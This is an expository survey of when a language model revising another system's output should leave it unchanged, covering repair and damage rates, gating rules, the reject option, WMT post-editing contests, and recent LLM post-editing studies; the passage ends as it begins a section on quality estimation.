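# When a language model should leave another model's output unchanged: abstention and conservative revision policies

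## The choice between keeping and revising, and how to count its effects

Language models often work on another system's output, for example by polishing a machine translation or tidying a speech recogniser's transcript of a phone call. The first system is the base predictor, its output is the base output, and the language model is the reviser. For each item, the reviser can either keep the base output, returning it unchanged, or revise it, replacing all or part of it. The base predictor and the reviser may be the same model, as when a model reviews its own first answer.

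Suppose a phone turns voicemail into text. It transcribes one message as "please cell the car before Friday", and the reviser changes "cell" to "sell". Correcting a wrong base output like this is called a repair. The phone transcribes another message as "ask for Jon Smyth at the desk", which is correct because the recogniser took the spelling from the owner's contact list. The reviser changes the name to "John Smith", the more common spelling. This is damage, because the base output was right and the revision made it wrong. The owner sees only the final text and will probably never notice the error.

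More complex policies are judged against two simple baselines. The always-keep baseline never revises, and the always-revise baseline accepts every revision. Policies between these two use a gate, which is a rule or classifier that decides for each item whether to keep or revise.

Keeping is a form of abstention, though researchers more often use that word for declining to answer at all. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat abstention as withholding answers that are likely to be wrong. They measure it by coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the error rate among those answers. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more right ones, but neither difference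 shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain.

A reviser that keeps an output does not raise this difficulty, because the phone's owner still gets a transcript. Coverage is 100% under every policy, and a kept output is right or wrong like any other, so plain accuracy over all items is a fair measure. However, keeping protects the user less than abstaining does, because a wrong base output that is kept still reaches the user.

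### Four outcomes and two rates

An evaluator can score each item before and after revision with the same yes-or-no test, such as whether it matches a reference answer or passes a unit test. Each item then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it passed before revision and whether it passed after.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Base output right** | preserved | damage |
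| **Base output wrong** | repair | persistent error |

The "preserved" cell can include many changes, because a yes-or-no test doesn't detect when a reviser rewords a correct sentence into another correct one. Over-editing is any change to an output, or part of one, that needed no change. Damage is the part of over-editing that such a test can detect.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives two rates from the table. The repair rate, c, is the share of wrong base outputs that revision makes right. The damage rate, γ, is the share of right base outputs that revision makes wrong. Other papers use the terms correction and corruption, recovery and harm, or fix and break. The two rates have different denominators, and most of what follows depends on this difference.

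Let p₀ be the accuracy of the base outputs and p₁ the accuracy after revision. Wrong base outputs make up 1 − p₀ of all items, and revision repairs a share c of them, which adds (1 − p₀)c to accuracy. Right base outputs make up p₀ of all items, and revision spoils a share γ of them, which takes away p₀γ. Items in the other two cells leave the score where it was. So:

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

This is bookkeeping and needs no assumption about how the reviser works. It holds exactly for any set of items with both outcomes on record. Revision raises accuracy when the right-hand side is positive, and dividing by 1 − p₀ gives the break-even condition:

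c > γ · p₀ / (1 − p₀)

The multiplier p₀/(1 − p₀) rises steeply with the base predictor's accuracy. Reitich points out that it is 3 when the predictor is right 75% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a reviser that damages more than one in 19 correct outputs lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, had already published the same identity, with 1 − γ called the "confidence level" and c the "critique score". They had models answer questions and then asked each question again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B damaged 8.3% of its right answers and repaired 44.9% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo damaged only 3.2% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it repaired 23.9% of its wrong answers and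 needed to repair about 47% to break even. Both models are well behind current ones, but a stronger base predictor leaves fewer errors to repair, so a larger share of them must be repaired to offset the same damage rate.

Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to determine the rates of damage and repair. Reitich revisits a published result in which GPT-4, revising its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems, went from 191 right to 183. Those totals are consistent with 8 damaged answers and no repairs, but also with 17 damaged answers and 9 repairs, and the second reviser would be far more promising to put behind a gate. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record of whether each answer was right before and after revision.

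### A worked example

Suppose a reviser repairs 40% of wrong answers (c = 0.40) and damages 3% of right ones (γ = 0.03), which are realistic rates. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of self-revision, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a repair rate of 40.8% and a damage rate of 7.5% with one revision method, and 47.1% and 4.5% with another. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports even closer rates for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, which repaired 40.1% of its wrong answers and damaged 3.3% of its right ones on a test of causal inference.

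Now apply this reviser to 2,000 outputs from each of two base predictors, one right 90% of the time and the other 95%.

| | p₀ = 0.90 | p₀ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong base outputs | 1,800 / 200 | 1,900 / 100 |
| Repairs | 80 | 40 |
| Damaged outputs | 54 | 57 |
| Always-keep accuracy | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Always-revise accuracy | 91.3% | 94.15% |
| Repair rate needed to break even | 27% | 57% |
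| Perfect-gate ceiling | 94.0% | 97.0% |

The same reviser gains 1.3 points in the first case and loses 0.85 in the second. It damages about as many outputs in both, 54 and 57, but the second case has half as many errors to repair. Zhang's small model had nearly the same rates but started from about 67%, and it gained 11.2 points.

Setting the gain to zero and solving for p₀ gives the base accuracy at which revision stops improving accuracy: c/(c + γ), or about 93% here. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two pairs of rates, it would be about 84% and 91%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if a model revises repeatedly and the two rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy converges on this same value wherever it began. With the rates of the example, accuracy would rise towards 93% from a base of 90% and fall towards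 it from a base of 95%. Their five-round runs with eight models followed the predicted curves closely.

The example holds c and γ fixed while p₀ changes, which probably overstates the benefit of revising, because the errors a stronger base predictor still makes tend to be the hard ones. In the 2024 experiments, Qwen-Max started at 96.1% on GSM8K and repaired only 11.5% of its errors. It still rose to 96.4% because it damaged just 0.1% of its right answers. Reitich warns against treating either rate as a property of a model, because each depends on the revising procedure, its inputs and the set of tasks.

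The last row of the table is the perfect-gate ceiling, the accuracy reached if every repair were accepted and every damaging revision blocked. With damage at zero, the identity reduces to p₀ + (1 − p₀)c. At a base accuracy of 95%, a reviser that loses 0.85 points when every revision is accepted could add 2 points with a perfect gate. The ceiling helps explain a poor always-revise result by showing whether the reviser repairs few or no errors, or makes useful repairs that are outweighed by unfiltered damage.

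Reaching the ceiling requires an answer key. A companion run to the GPT-4 result that Reitich re-examines used one to leave correct answers alone and revise only the others. Since no correct answer could be damaged, the rise in score from 191 to 195 must come from four corrected answers. A deployed system has no answer key, so the ceiling measures only the room for improvement.

A real gate accepts some damaging revisions and blocks some repairs. Suppose that at 95% base accuracy a gate accepts 30 of the 40 repairs and 17 of the 57 damaging revisions. It ends 13 items ahead of always keeping, at 95.65%. It ends 30 items ahead of always revising, because it blocked 40 damaging revisions and only 10 repairs. Zhang argues for reporting both comparisons. Comparing a gate only with always keeping credits it with gains that the reviser would have delivered without the gate. A gate that blocks too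 many repairs can beat always keeping and still do worse than always revising.

### Deciding item by item

The break-even condition settles whether to revise a whole population of items. A gate faces the same question about one item at a time, and it has to work with probabilities. For a given item, let the probability of repair be the chance that the base output is wrong and the revision right, and let the probability of damage be the chance that the base output is right and the revision wrong. (These are joint probabilities. The rates c and γ, by contrast, each take the state of the base output as given.) Let λ be the price of damage relative to repair, so that λ = 2 means one damaged output cancels two repairs. The expected benefit of revising is the probability of repair minus λ times the probability of damage, and the rule follows:

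revise when P(repair) > λ · P(damage)

Zhang expresses the value of a whole policy this way, with a further penalty for the computation that revision uses. The experiments cover only the case where λ = 1 and the computation penalty is zero.

At λ = 1 the rule maximises accuracy. The cases where both outputs are right cancel, so the rule is to revise when the revision is more likely to be right than the base output. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version for cascades, systems in which a cheap model answers first and may pass the item to an expensive one. With both models fixed, the best policy switches to the second when its probability of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of calling it.

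There are good reasons to set λ above 1, because a person may already have approved the base output, or the reviser's mistakes may read so smoothly that nobody catches them. The choice of λ can determine whether revising everything is worthwhile. In the 90% column of the table, 80 repairs outweigh 54 damaged outputs at λ = 1, but at λ = 2 the damage counts as 108 and revising everything becomes a net loss. Repairs and damage balance at a λ of about 1.5.

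The two baselines, always revise and always keep, are the extremes of the rule. At λ = 0, damage has no weight, so any chance of repair justifies a revision and the policy is to always revise. (If an item has no chance of repair, keeping and revising score the same.) As λ grows without limit, any chance of damage is enough to rule out a revision, and the policy becomes always keep. A conservative revision policy is one with a high λ, whether its designers set the number explicitly or it results from a cautious prompt or a training penalty.

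Prompts give only coarse control over where a model falls on this scale. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a prompt stressing confidence in its answers, its average damage rate across three benchmarks fell from 9.1% to 3.8%, but its repair rate also fell, from 29.3% to 14.6%. A prompt urging it to look for errors raised the repair rate to 48.7% and the damage rate to 32.2%. Both prompts moved the two rates in the same direction, whereas a gate has the harder task of reducing damage on the items where it is likely while preserving repairs on the others.

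Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a gate based only on the first model's confidence works only when ranking items by that confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the first model's advantage over the second. This holds if the second model is equally reliable on every item. It can fail if the second model is a specialist, good on some kinds of item and poor on others, because the specialist may be even less reliable on the items the first model finds hard. It can also fail with noisy labels, where neither model can do better than chance on some items and calling the second one doesn't help. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) builds this comparison into training. Its gate learns to pick out items that the small model gets wrong and the large model gets right, which is the repair cell of the table.

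A gate can also act either before or after the reviser runs. If it acts before, it saves the computation for every revision it declines, but it has to predict what the revision would have been. If it acts after, it can compare the two outputs, but the computation has already been done. Zhang distinguishes the two because only the first kind saves computation.

### From the reject option to a fixed fallback

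The rule comes from earlier work on pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a recogniser with a reject option, which lets it reject an item instead of classifying it. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a smaller loss k, the recogniser should reject whenever its chance of error exceeds k. With k = 0.2, it classifies an item only when it is at least 80% sure.

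Choosing a value for k is hard in some applications. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses an alternative, which is to set a maximum error rate for accepted items and accept as many as that limit allows. Similarly, a designer who cannot choose a value for λ could set a maximum damage rate for a revision policy and accept as many repairs as possible within it.

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every rejection, regardless of what happens to the item next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) study a setting they call learning to defer, in which a model either predicts or passes the case to an outside decision-maker, such as a doctor. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule it should reject such cases, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should predict. They prove that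 the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every item.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treat "defer" as one more label in a standard classification problem. The best rule in their setting is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. They also give a loss function whose minimum recovers this rule, so a model can learn it directly through ordinary training.

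Keeping a base predictor's output is equivalent to deferring to an expert, with the reviser in the classifier's role. Madras and colleagues allowed for this case, since their decision-maker could be a proprietary model that nobody can retrain. A fixed base predictor still changes the problem in three ways. First, its output already exists, so only revising takes further work, whereas in learning to defer the main expense is usually the expert's time. Second, the reviser can read the base output before deciding, while the classifiers in these papers have to guess how well the expert will do. Third, only the reviser and its gate can adapt, because the base predictor is fixed. Mozannar and Sontag argue that a classifier of limited capacity should concentrate on the cases its expert gets wrong. By the same reasoning, a reviser benefits more from being good at the base predictor's particular errors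 than from being good at the task in general.

The reviser's own confidence is also a poor guide to whether it should revise. If it is 90% sure of its revision and the base output has a 97% chance of being right, it should keep that output. If it is only 40% sure and the base output has a 10% chance of being right, it should revise, at least when λ is 1. A constant penalty for keeping would get at least one of these cases wrong, whatever its value.

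Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, study a problem close to the reviser's. Their model edits a sentence taken from a longer passage so that it makes sense by itself, and they want it to edit only when the edit is very likely to be correct, because the words belong to an author. They freeze the editing model, have people mark its edits as acceptable or not, and train a separate rejector that sees both the passage and the proposed edit. The penalty for rejecting an edit is still the same for every sentence, so an edit with an 85% chance of being correct gets the same treatment whether the author's sentence was already clear out of context or made no sense without the paragraph around it.

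## Translation contests in which doing nothing was hard to beat, 2015 to 2019

In automatic post-editing, a second system, the reviser, corrects a machine translation before a person reads it. The translation system is the base predictor, and its draft is the base output. The reviser reads the source sentence and the draft, then returns a final translation. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (Chatterjee, 2019) explains that this can be worth doing because many translation agencies buy drafts from an outside service that they cannot retrain and that repeats its mistakes. The agencies' translators correct these mistakes every day, and a reviser can learn from their corrections.

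WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, added a post-editing contest in 2015. The organisers gave each team more than ten thousand training examples, each with a source sentence, a draft translation and a human correction of that draft. The teams then revised new drafts whose corrections the organisers held back. The official baseline, which the organisers called "do-nothing", left every draft unchanged.

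The main score was translation edit rate (TER), the smallest number of edits that would turn a translation into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a phrase. TER is usually given as a percentage, and lower is better. The reference was the human correction of the same draft, so a draft that the translator had left alone scored 0, and any change to it could only raise the score.

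In an example from Chatterjee, a translation system rendered "All values, even primitive values, are objects" as "alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, handelt es sich um Objekte", which mixes two German constructions. The reference adds "Bei" at the start and changes three endings, so the draft is 4 edits from a reference of 13 words, counting punctuation, for a TER of 31. A reviser wrote "Alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, sind Objekte", which is 8 edits from the reference, for a TER of 62. Chatterjee presents this as over-correction, but the revised sentence is good German and the draft is not. Its TER is double the draft's because the reviser chose a different repair from the one in the reference. TER therefore favours doing nothing to some extent, because every reference began as a light edit of the draft.

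### The first contest

Four teams sent seven entries to the 2015 contest, which used news text translated from English into Spanish. All seven scored worse than the unchanged drafts, which served as the baseline. The drafts scored 22.91 and the best entry scored 23.23, on a scale where lower is better.

One of the losing teams worked out why. In *Why Predicting Post-Edition is so Hard?*, Wisniewski, Pécheux and Yvon (2015) start from the fact that about three words in four were already right. Let r be the share of wrong words that a reviser finds, q the share of those that it corrects properly, and s the share of the words it changes that really were wrong. As a multiple of the original number of errors, the errors left after revision are:

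(1 − r) + r(1 − q) + r(1 − s)/s

The terms count the wrong words the reviser missed, the wrong words it failed to fix and the right words it spoiled. Revision helps if the total is below 1, which simplifies to s > 1/(1 + q). This is the same break-even condition, applied to words instead of whole outputs. With q at 0.8, which the team considered optimistic, at least 56% of the changed words must have been wrong. If the reviser picked words at random, about 25% would be. The paper gives the requirement as an F1 score (an average of r and s) above 0.7, which is equivalent to 56% if the reviser finds every wrong word. Most word-level error detectors of the time scored far below that.

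The human corrections were also inconsistent. Spanish questions open with an inverted question mark, and 203 drafts of questions in the training data lacked one. The people correcting them left it out of 108, so a rule that always inserted the mark would have produced correct Spanish punctuation but disagreed with the reference in most cases. When Wisniewski and colleagues added such a rule for questions and exclamations, TER on their development data worsened from 23.40 to 23.71.

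The organisers had collected these corrections from crowd workers. They later asked professional translators to correct 221 of the same drafts and used the professional versions as references. The untouched drafts had a TER of 23.85 and the crowd workers' corrections 29.18 (lower is better), so by this measure even human revision made the drafts worse. Chatterjee reports that the organisers also trained a reviser on software manuals that professionals had corrected, where the same phrases and mistakes recur. It lowered TER by 3.55 points.

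### Large gains on weak drafts, small gains on strong ones

From 2016, the contest used professional corrections and specialised text, mostly on information technology. The table shows the scores of the untouched drafts and the best entry in each contest.

| Contest | Drafts from | Do nothing (TER) | Best entry (TER) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 English–Spanish | phrase-based system | 22.91 | 23.23 | +0.32 |
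| 2016 English–German | phrase-based system | 24.76 | 21.52 | −3.24 |
| 2017 English–German | phrase-based system | 24.48 | 19.60 | −4.88 |
| 2017 German–English | phrase-based system | 15.55 | 15.29 | −0.26 |
| 2018 English–German | phrase-based system | 24.24 | 18.00 | −6.24 |
| 2018 English–German | neural system | 16.84 | 16.46 | −0.38 |
| 2019 English–German | neural system | 16.84 | 16.06 | −0.78 |
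| 2019 English–Russian | neural system | 16.16 | 16.59 | +0.43 |

Phrase-based systems assemble a translation from a stored table of phrase pairs, while neural systems use a single network to write the whole sentence. Revision systems adopted neural networks before the translation systems they corrected did. The 2016 winner was a neural network trained on many artificial examples, and by 2017 every team's main English–German entry beat the do-nothing baseline.

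Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2016), in *CUNI System for WMT16 Automatic Post-Editing and Multimodal Translation Tasks*, found that their network struggled to learn that one of its two inputs was already almost correct, and it paraphrased the draft. They then retrained it to output a list of operations (keep, delete or insert a word) instead of a sentence. With a few punctuation rules added, this version scored 24.36 on validation data, against 24.81 for the untouched drafts.

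In 2018 the organisers had the same kind of text translated by both a phrase-based and a neural system, and the best gain fell from 6.24 points on the phrase-based drafts to 0.38 on the neural ones. In *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues (2018) attribute the drop mainly to the quality of the drafts. Translators had left 25.2% of the neural drafts unchanged, compared with 15.0% of the phrase-based ones. The neural drafts also contained fewer word-order mistakes, so more of the remaining errors concerned word choice, where revisers were less reliable. Teams had less than half as much real training data for the neural drafts, which probably also reduced the gain. But draft quality still seems to be the main cause, because in the 2017 German–English contest the best gain was only 0.26 points on phrase-based drafts, 45% of which translators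 had left unchanged.

Sentence counts show the same pattern. The best reviser of phrase-based drafts changed 1,641 of 2,000 sentences, bringing 1,111 closer to the reference and moving 331 further away. The best reviser of neural drafts changed 276 of 1,023 sentences, bringing 131 closer and moving 77 further away.

Human raters saw even less benefit from revising the neural drafts. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 for how much of the source's meaning it conveyed. On phrase-based drafts, the best reviser raised the average from 75.9 to 93.3, compared with 95.9 for human corrections. On neural drafts, the best reviser averaged 91.1 and the unchanged drafts averaged 90.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

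Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt of Microsoft and Roman Grundkiewicz of the University of Edinburgh won the phrase-based half of the 2018 contest and finished within 0.04 points of first place in the neural half. In *MS-UEdin Submission to the WMT2018 APE Shared Task* (2018), they suggest that neural post-editing might be at an end for strong neural systems trained on the right kind of text. The system that produced the drafts sometimes built non-existent words out of word fragments, and they thought most of their own gain probably came from correcting these errors, which the system's developers could easily have prevented. They argue that no entry would have beaten the translation system if its developers had put as much effort into it as the teams put into their revisers.

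The 2019 results did little to settle this. Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues (2019) report in *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* that four teams beat the 2018 winner's score on English–German and the best gain doubled to 0.78. But the organisers had reused the 2018 test set, so the drafts still contained the avoidable errors.

No entry beat the baseline of leaving drafts unchanged on new English–Russian drafts from Microsoft's production system. Translators had left 61.4% of these drafts unchanged. If a draft counts as correct only when the translator left it unchanged, the multiplier p₀/(1 − p₀) in the break-even condition was about 0.18 for the phrase-based drafts of 2018, 0.34 for the neural ones and 1.6 for the English–Russian ones. The best English–Russian entry changed only 92 of 1,023 sentences, but it improved 17 of them and made 49 worse.

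### Unbabel's penalty on new words

The translation company Unbabel had the lowest TER on English–German in 2019, in a statistical tie with three other teams. *Unbabel's Submission to the WMT2019 APE Shared Task* (Lopes, Farajian and colleagues, 2019) describes its reviser, which was built from BERT, an early pretrained language model. The reviser reads the source and the draft together and writes the final translation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no separate option to keep the draft, so it has to reproduce every token to leave a draft unchanged.

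At each step the reviser gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Unbabel's "conservativeness penalty", δ (the paper's symbol is c, which already stands for the repair rate), changes the scores as follows:

- if token v appears in the source or the draft, its score stays the same
- if token v appears in neither, its score becomes score(v) − δ

The usual search for the best translation then runs on the adjusted scores. Tokens from the source are exempt from the penalty so that the reviser can copy names and product terms. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz had used a similar penalty in 2016 with a fixed value of 1, and Unbabel made the value adjustable.

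The team tried values of the penalty δ from 0 to 5 on development data. Keeping every draft scored 15.08 (lower is better), while accepting every revision from the reviser without a penalty scored 15.65. With δ = 1.5, the reviser scored 14.84, which is 0.81 points better than without the penalty but only 0.24 better than doing nothing, so most of the penalty's benefit came from avoiding harmful revisions. Because the team picked δ on the same data, the official test is a fairer check on the whole system. The system scored 16.06 on that test, against 16.84 for the untouched drafts.

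The best results came from subtracting the penalty δ from the log probability of each new token, meaning one that is not in the draft. A penalty of 1.5 divides the token's probability by about 4.5 (e to the power 1.5), so the reviser replaces a draft word only if its unpenalized probability for the new word is at least 4.5 times as high. For a single word, this is like setting λ, the weight given to damage relative to repair, at about 4.5.

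A λ that high is surprising, because TER counts a wrongly changed word the same as a wrongly kept one. If the reviser's probabilities had been accurate, a λ near 1 should have worked best. The best value was much higher, which suggests that the reviser was overconfident about its new words and that the penalty partly corrected for this.

Unbabel's second device was to weight each training example by 1 − TER, where TER measures how far the draft was from its human correction. A perfect draft had a weight of 1, and a draft that needed edits amounting to 40% of its length had a weight of 0.6. Nearly correct drafts, which teach a reviser to copy, therefore counted most. Lopes and colleagues admit that this seems backwards, since the drafts with the most errors have the most corrections to learn from. They argue that a reviser of strong translations mainly needs to learn to make few changes.

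We don't know how much the weighting helped, because every run used it and the team says it had no time for an ablation (runs that each remove one component). The development scores do isolate the effect of the penalty, because they compare the same trained reviser with and without it. The official score also reflects a synthetic training set of 3.3 million examples, chosen to resemble the test text.

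### What one penalty for every sentence can do

A uniform penalty needs no retraining, and a developer can tune it in an afternoon on a modest set of corrected drafts. It keeps changes about which the reviser is very confident and drops doubtful ones, but it adds no information about whether a particular draft is wrong. The same penalty, δ, applies to perfect and garbled drafts alike, and a value that suits text where a quarter of the drafts are perfect may be far too low where 61% are.

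The number of new words also does not show whether a change is needed. In Chatterjee's example, the human correction introduces four words that are in neither the source nor the draft ("Bei", "allen", "Werten" and "Grundwerten"). The reviser's rewrite introduces two, "sind" and the capitalised "Alle". If the penalty counted whole words, it would be twice as large for the human correction, which the contest rewarded, as for the reviser's rewrite. The penalty also does not apply to deletions or changes in word order.

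The contest results suggest that good entries differed from bad ones in the share of their changes that were improvements, more than in how much they edited. Translators had changed about three-quarters of the English–German drafts, and Unbabel's reviser, even with the penalty, changed 36%. Of the 366 sentences it changed, 187 improved and 110 got worse. The entry from POSTECH, a South Korean university, changed only 207, of which 127 improved and 41 got worse, and its TER was almost the same, at 16.11. Across all the entries, Chatterjee and colleagues found no relation between how much a system edited and where it ranked.

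Raising that share requires predicting which drafts need work, as quality estimators in the 2024 and 2025 contests would try to do. A 2019 team from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler made an early attempt. A classifier or a search for similar past examples labelled each draft as needing no editing, light editing or heavy editing, and the reviser received the label along with the draft. On English–German, the team's main entry improved 115 sentences and made 50 worse, a better ratio than Unbabel's, though its TER was slightly higher at 16.37. On English–Russian, both of the team's entries scored more than three points worse than the unedited drafts.

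## Language models as translation post-editors, with and without a quality check

In the early contests, each team trained its own networks on thousands of corrected drafts to revise translations. A general-purpose language model can revise a translation from a prompt alone, and it has been trained on far more text in both languages. It still has to recognise which drafts need no work, and a model that translates well may fail to do so.

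### Strong drafts and twenty examples

*LangMark* (2025), a dataset from the translation company Welocalize and Duke University, contains 206,983 human post-edits. Each item pairs a short English text from the marketing documents of the software company Smartsheet with a draft translation and a professional linguist's correction. The target languages are German, French, Spanish, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese, Russian and Japanese. The base predictor, which produced the drafts, was a translation system tailored to Smartsheet, so it already used much of the company's vocabulary. Its drafts were closer to the linguists' versions than translations from Google, DeepL, Microsoft or Amazon were, though part of that lead must come from the linguists having started from its drafts.

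The team tested eight language models from 2024 as revisers on a tenth of the data. Each prompt contained the English source, the draft, 20 similar English texts with the linguists' final translations, and a statement that the draft might need no changes. The table shows chrF scores for three of the models. This metric scores an output from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters it shares with the linguist's version, and higher is better.

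| Target language | Draft unchanged | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81.29 | 81.41 | 81.16 | 78.44 |
| French | 81.96 | 82.75 | 82.34 | 80.31 |
| Spanish | 86.07 | 86.62 | 86.44 | 82.73 |
| Italian | 89.58 | 89.79 | 89.10 | 85.10 |
| Portuguese | 89.44 | 89.21 | 89.03 | 86.47 |
| Russian | 68.90 | 69.68 | 70.13 | 68.63 |
| Japanese | 70.22 | 73.94 | 72.93 | 67.14 |

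GPT-4o beat the always-keep baseline in every language except Portuguese, where no model did. Qwen2.5-72B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku each beat it in four languages, and Llama 3.1 70B beat it in Russian. These scores contradict the paper's statement that only GPT-4o improved on the drafts, though some of the margins are negligible, such as 0.01 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku in Spanish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini scored below the baseline in all seven languages.

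GPT-4o beat the baseline in six languages with the 20 examples and in four without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, scored higher without them in every language except Russian. Each example paired an English text with its finished translation but left out the draft, so a model could learn Smartsheet's terminology from the examples but not when a linguist had accepted a draft unchanged.

*LangMark* also measures whether the models edited the right texts. Recall is the share of drafts changed by the linguist that the model also changed. Precision is the share of drafts changed by the model that the linguist also changed. GPT-4o had high precision but lower recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher recall but often changed drafts that the linguist had accepted.

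Both measures count whether an edit was needed, not whether it was right. Suppose the linguist changed 60 of 100 drafts, and a model changes 50, of which 40 are among the linguist's 60. Precision is 80% and recall is 67%, even if all 40 edits replace one wrong word with another. Recall is therefore only an upper limit on the repair rate. The same counts do give a damage rate if the linguist's version is the only right answer. The model changed 10 of the 40 drafts that the linguist had accepted, so its damage rate would be 25%.

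This difference helps explain why the conservative models scored best. As in the WMT contests, any change to a draft that the linguist accepted moves it away from the reference. A change to a faulty draft raises the score only if it comes close to the linguist's wording, which was hard to guess. Many drafts were acceptable translations that did not suit a marketing document or the client's terminology, and the linguists had glossaries and lists of terms to leave in English. One of GPT-4o's edits replaced the Italian "pannelli di controllo" with "dashboard", which is more a house preference than a correction. When needed edits raise the score only some of the time and needless ones always lower it, a model does better by editing only where it has good reason to.

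But editing less did not guarantee a high score. Gemini 1.5 Flash made the fewest edits and scored below GPT-4o in every language. All eight models made fewer edits than the linguists, so none edited too much in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closer than most to the linguists' amount of editing but had some of the lowest scores.

### How often a reviser edits, and which drafts it picks

Newer models can revise much more heavily. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) gave open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families human translations to post-edit. Human editors had already revised the same drafts, which covered 54 languages and regional varieties. The models overwrote 87% to 99% of the drafts, while the human editors changed 52.2% (the paper gives 42.8% elsewhere). The Gemma 4 models left 6% to 8% of drafts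 unchanged, and the Qwen3 models left 1% to 3%.

Two features of the test probably raised these numbers. The instructions referred to quality and improvement, which encourages changes, and some passages were whole paragraphs, which give a reviser more chances to change at least one word. But the human editors left about half of the same passages unchanged.

Whether all this editing did harm depended on the model. On MetricX-24, an automatic error score from 0 to 25 where lower is better, the untouched human drafts averaged 3.02. Revision by Gemma 4 31B, the largest Gemma model in the study, lowered the average to 2.90, or 2.76 when the model reasoned before answering. Every other model's revisions scored worse on average than the untouched drafts, by as much as 2.7 points for an OLMo model. Gemma 4 31B changed more than nine drafts in ten, so a model can over-edit heavily and still improve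 the average slightly if its rewrites are good enough. However, a translator who gets such a draft back has to check nearly every passage again.

The models also tended to revise different drafts than people did. Human editors were slightly more likely to revise a translation that followed the English closely, while every model was slightly more likely to revise one with freer, more idiomatic phrasing. These correlations are weak, at 0.03 for people and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models, so they explain very little about any one draft. They do suggest that when the models left a draft unchanged, which was rare, they did not judge it the way an editor would.

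Training on corrections can also have the opposite effect, making a model leave drafts unchanged. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, fine-tuned small models to revise translations from English into Sinhala, one of Sri Lanka's main languages. In a close analysis of 200 literary drafts, all of which a human editor had changed, the fine-tuned model copied 143 (71.5%) word for word. It edited the other 57, and 8 of those edits (4.0% of all 200 drafts) matched the editor's.

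Gemma 3 1B kept drafts that needed work, and its edits did more harm than good, although it would look conservative if judged by its keep rate alone. On the full literary test set, its revisions had a TER of 25.85, compared with 24.98 for the untouched drafts (lower is better). An exact match is a strict test, though, and 49.5% of the human edits to literary texts were purely stylistic, so many of the 143 copied drafts might have satisfied a reader.

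To test whether any of the model's edits were worth keeping, Wijesiri and colleagues used a penalty much like Unbabel's δ, but applied it to any token that does not appear near the current position in the draft. Unbabel had found a penalty value that beat both free editing and copying. No value did so for Gemma 3 1B on the Sinhala literary texts. Its TER improved steadily as the penalty rose, then levelled off at the score of the untouched drafts. The larger Gemma 3 4B gained only 0.15 points over the drafts.

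The same method helped on other drafts. On poor Sinhala drafts with a TER of 59.19, fine-tuning lowered the score to 56.89, and a moderate penalty lowered it to 55.21. On English–Marathi drafts, which were about as good as the Sinhala literary ones, TER was 22.93 for the unchanged drafts, 22.24 after free revision and 21.73 with the penalty. Draft quality therefore can't fully explain the Sinhala literary result. Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the Sinhala editors, who were free to make optional changes of style, fixed similar sentences in conflicting ways, so the model had no stable pattern to learn. They call their evidence correlational. Removing the stylistic examples and retraining the model did not improve it, which they attribute to inconsistency in the remaining edits.

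They also tested whether the model's own confidence could separate good edits from bad. It did not, so a reviser like this needs outside information to decide what to keep. On the literary texts, the average probability was 0.81 for tokens in correct edits and 0.80 for tokens in unnecessary ones. Tokens that the model copied averaged 0.95 whether or not the editor had changed them. Relaxing the penalty wherever the model seemed confident gave worse results than a constant penalty, including on the Marathi drafts, where editing helped.

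### Checking quality before the edit

Quality estimation scores a translation against its source text, without a reference translation. COMETKiwi, a common estimator, is a neural network trained on human ratings, and it returns a score between 0 and 1. An estimator can be used to decide whether to edit a draft, to choose between the draft and the edited version, or to mark the words that the reviser may change.

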